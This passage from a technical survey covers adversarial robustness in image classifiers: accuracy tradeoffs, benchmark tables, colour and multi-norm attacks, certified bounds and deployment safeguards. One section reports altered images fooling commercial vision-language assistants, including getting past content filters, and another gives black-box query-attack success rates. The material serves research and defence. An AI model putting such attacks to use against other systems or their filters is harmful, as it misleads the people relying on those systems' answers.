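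Researchers disagree about whether photographs are like this. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that people are not fooled by imperceptible changes, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. They attribute the tradeoff to limited data. In a simplified version of their example, an input consists of two numbers, the correct answer is always the first, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its examples. Without any examples, both weights are zero. After one correct example, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, both weights are 0.5, so the irrelevant second number now affects every prediction. If its variance is ten times that of the first number, the average squared error rises to 2.75 times its earlier value, even though the added example was correct.

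Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, and can do similar harm. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the resulting drop in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data was scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it on full datasets. Adding synthetic images to the training data later raised the clean accuracy of a robust WideResNet-70-16 by eight points and also improved its robust accuracy, which supports the limited-data explanation.

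In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, and proved that a classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust. They blame current training methods for failing to find one. However, Prach and Lampert's construction shows that such a classifier can exist yet be impossible to learn from the available examples.

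Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the conflict to how researchers define robust error. Suppose an image is ambiguous and the true probability of "cat" is 70%, while for a slightly altered version it is 80%. The usual objective compares the network's output on the altered image with the 70% that belongs to the original, so it penalises a network that correctly answers 80%. Their alternative compares each output with the true probabilities for the same altered image:

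E[ max over x′ of KL(p_true(x′), p_model(x′)) ].

A perfectly accurate model then also has zero robust error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images, so Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence in the training loss with a squared difference, which their theory links to the new objective. With a million synthetic images, this change and a lower TRADES weight (β = 3) raised a WideResNet-28-10 from 85.97% to 88.61% clean accuracy and from 60.73% to 61.04% robust accuracy. Most of the gain in clean accuracy depended on the lower weight, since at β = 6 it reached only 86.64%. They accept that a trade-off remains in practice when data is limited.

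*VanillaBench* measures the current cost by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last three columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lose:

| Benchmark | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against a similar architecture | Loss against the best ordinary model | Same, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.49% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
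| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.61% | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.12% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the ordinary model may have a better design or far more training data. Comparing similar architectures is fairer, but about half of the matches use a related design rather than the same one. On ImageNet, the ordinary networks were trained with an older recipe, so the real loss is probably larger than this comparison shows. Only two robust models beat their matched counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

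The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 99.50% accuracy on ordinary images. The vision transformer has 95.76%, so it makes more than eight times as many mistakes on them.

### Larger budgets, other norms, colours and patches

Robust accuracy falls sharply as the perturbation budget grows, even when the network is trained for the budget it is tested on. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained the same small CIFAR-10 network design separately for two budgets. Its robust accuracy was 72.41% at 2/255 and 41.99% at 8/255. An attacker who exceeds the training budget can do even more damage. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above its training budget.

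Each norm allows different changes to an image. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by half its range, 16 times as far as an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. An L1 budget limits the sum of all changes, so a budget of 12 can switch 12 values from 0 to 1. *S2O* (2026) therefore reports union accuracy, the share of images that withstand attacks under all three norms. Union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the most damaging norm, but it can be much lower. If three attacks fool 30%, 40% and 50% of the images, union accuracy is at most 50%, and it could be zero if the attacks fool largely different images.

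Colour changes expose a larger gap. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, compared training methods on CIFAR-100 under an L-infinity attack and under ACE, an attack that shifts colours across the whole image:

| Training method | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

A network trained with RAMP, which uses attacks bounded by several norms, did as well under the L-infinity attack as a network trained on that attack alone, but it had almost no protection against colour changes. MNG protected better against colour changes but did worse under the L-infinity attack.

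Xie and colleagues explain the conflict using the gradient of the loss. Resisting small pixel changes requires a short gradient, while resisting colour changes requires one with no component in the directions that change colour. The network must also stay sensitive to whatever distinguishes the classes. Suppose there are only two directions, the first of which changes colour, and the useful signal lies along (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient's dot product with this signal must be at least 1, the shortest possible gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. Without the colour component, the shortest is (0, 1.25), so a small pixel change can raise the loss 25% faster.

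TaFD separates the two tasks to avoid this conflict. Pixel attacks mostly change fine detail and colour attacks mostly change broad areas, so a small classifier first predicts the type of attack and then sends the image through filters trained for that type. TaFD has the best balance in the table, but its accuracy under the L-infinity attack is only about half of RAMP's. The classifier also gives attackers a new target, so a demanding test would include changes that make it choose the wrong filters.

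Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 types of attack, including blur, fog, snow, JPEG compression and attacks limited by three different norms. They took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted L-infinity attacks and trained it briefly on one type after another. Training on norm-limited attacks improved resistance to most of the other types, but training on the other types usually reduced resistance to norm-limited attacks. Summed over all the pairs they measured, the losses outweighed the gains. They cite small pixel changes and rotations as a standard example of threats that one network struggles to resist at the same time.

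Generating all 21 attacks at every step would take too much computation, so their method chooses one at a time:

1. It gives each attack type a score, which rises if training on that type has recently lowered the loss under the same attack and under the others.
2. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of choices so far and n is how often it has chosen this type. After 1,000 choices, the bonus is 1.18 for a type chosen 10 times and 0.37 for one chosen 100 times.
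3. It picks the next type at random, favouring high scores, and trains on one batch.

Wang and colleagues report that their method gives better overall robustness than two earlier random schedules. Since training on norm-limited attacks also helps against most other changes, a developer who expects several threats can reasonably start with a network trained against L-infinity attacks and then train it against the others.

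Patches need separate training too, since PGD training protected Guesmi and colleagues' network much less than training on patches did.

### Larger images and more classes

RobustBench halves the L-infinity budget for ImageNet, to 4/255, but robust accuracy is still lower than on CIFAR-10. The 30 ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* average 46.69%, compared with 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models at the full budget. Extra data helps here too. Huang, Chen and Lin reached 56.4% with four million synthetic images.

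Part of the difficulty comes from the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has the same image size, budget and number of training images as CIFAR-10, but ten times as many classes, so it has only 500 training images per class. The 38 robust models for CIFAR-100 average 32.12% robust accuracy, 21 percentage points lower than the models for CIFAR-10.

The computation needed for training limits how far developers can apply the CIFAR-10 method to larger datasets. The record WideResNet processed 500 million images, or 10,000 for every original photograph. At the same ratio, ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs would require about 13 billion images, each with about 50 times as many pixel values at the usual size.

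This drawback is one reason to look for robustness without adversarial training. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026) built a network from coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a consistent state, which may dampen a local disturbance. They trained it first to predict one view of an image from another and then to classify images. They report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, which would be higher than that of any adversarially trained network.

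However, the oscillators start in random states, and the main attack averaged over only 20 draws per step. Habibi and colleagues also ran transferred and query-based attacks. The result depends heavily on the oscillators' dimension. Increasing it from two to four raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. As with the random winner-take-all networks, the figure should be tested with an independent adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

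### How much researchers can prove

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, which gives a lower bound, is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no change within the budget makes the network's answer wrong. Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for L2 changes. For L-infinity changes, researchers usually train networks to make such proofs easier.

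A common method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel value is 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, the range is 0.47 to 0.53. Each layer computes the lowest and highest outputs that its input ranges allow. The image is safe if the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

The ranges are often too wide, because the method treats the units in a layer as independent. Suppose two units both compute x₁ − x₂. Each can vary by 0.06 in either direction, so the method allows their difference to be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.12, although it is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

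Melis and colleagues combine this method with adversarial training. They first train a teacher network with PGD, and then a student network of the same design with the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher(x), student(x′)) + α · L_IBP.

The first term makes the student's output on an attacked image match the teacher's output on the original. The second is the loss computed from the ranges, and α sets the balance. After training, a slower and more exact program tries to prove robustness for each test image. The CIFAR-10 results were:

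| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The teachers score zero because the program could not verify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the zeros do not mean that attacks would succeed. For the student at 8/255, the proof and the attack together place the true robust accuracy between 35.84% and 36.69%, but its clean accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's.

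SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, but this is still almost 35 points below the vision transformer's measured 74.97%. Much of that difference probably comes from the transformer's size and training data, because on the same small network the student's certified accuracy was only about six points below the teacher's score under AutoAttack. Exact verification can take exponentially longer as networks grow, so nobody can simply apply it to the leading models. A proof also applies only to its own threat model, so a certificate for 8/255 does not cover a colour change that exceeds this budget.

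### Models that take images and text

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested slightly altered images on six commercial AI models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of tests involving mistaken identity and content filters, the attacks' success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The assistants answered confidently about something other than what a person would see in the picture.

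Training an assistant to be honest and refuse harmful requests does not stop altered images from misleading it, because it can follow its rules correctly and still be wrong about what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resistance to altered images is now a practical safety problem and remains largely unsolved.

A model that is more accurate on unaltered images is not necessarily more resistant to attack. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, on questions about photographs. Altering the images made both models less accurate. Llama was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly with larger changes.

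Neither study measured what adversarial training would add to such a model. Part of the method should carry over, because a budget for pixel changes is as easy to define as before. Defining a wrong answer is harder, because a ten-class classifier has only nine wrong answers for each image, while an assistant can describe a picture incorrectly in countless ways. Rando and colleagues describe the same difficulty for text. Training would also have to cover far more subjects and tasks than CIFAR-10 does, and generating attacks throughout would take extra computation.

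### Safeguards outside the model

A deployer can limit how often each user may query the model. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, measured how many queries attackers need when they see only the model's scores. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with up to 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of about 13/255. The last column shows the same attacks against their defence, which changes the scores but not the predicted class:

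| Attack | Success without defence | Average queries when successful | Success with altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L-infinity | 99.4% | 112 | 30.7% |
| Sign, L-infinity | 99.0% | 230 | 14.5% |
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7% | 546 | 0.9% |
| BrusLe, L0 | 79.8% | 235 | 38.6% |

A limit of 1,000 queries would therefore do little to protect an undefended network. A useful limit would have to be much lower and cover all the accounts an attacker might open. An adversarially trained network should withstand more queries, since AutoAttack, which includes 5,000 queries of Square Attack, fails on most images. But a query limit does not stop an attacker who prepares images on a substitute network.

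Altering the scores masks the gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. Because the predicted class stays the same, an attack that uses only the final label gets the same answers as before. The adaptive tests were also weak. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary Square Attack.

A second check helps only if it fails on different images from the model it is checking. Another neural network may fail on the same ones, as He and colleagues found with their detectors. People are a better check against small changes. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, three people and GPT-4 could between them still recognise most of the attacked images that fooled the network. The reviewer has to look at the image itself, because the model's wrong answer may be plausible. Checking every image this way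 would remove most of the benefit of automation, so it suits decisions that are rare or where a mistake would be serious.

The case for limiting the harm a successful attack can do rests on arithmetic rather than experiments. If an attack succeeds on 25% of images and the attacker can choose among ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Even the best network on CIFAR-10 would therefore probably fail against an attacker who needs only one success. A deployer can reduce the damage by capping the value of any transaction the model may approve, delaying steps that are hard to undo, or requiring separate evidence before the model's answer gives access to anything important.
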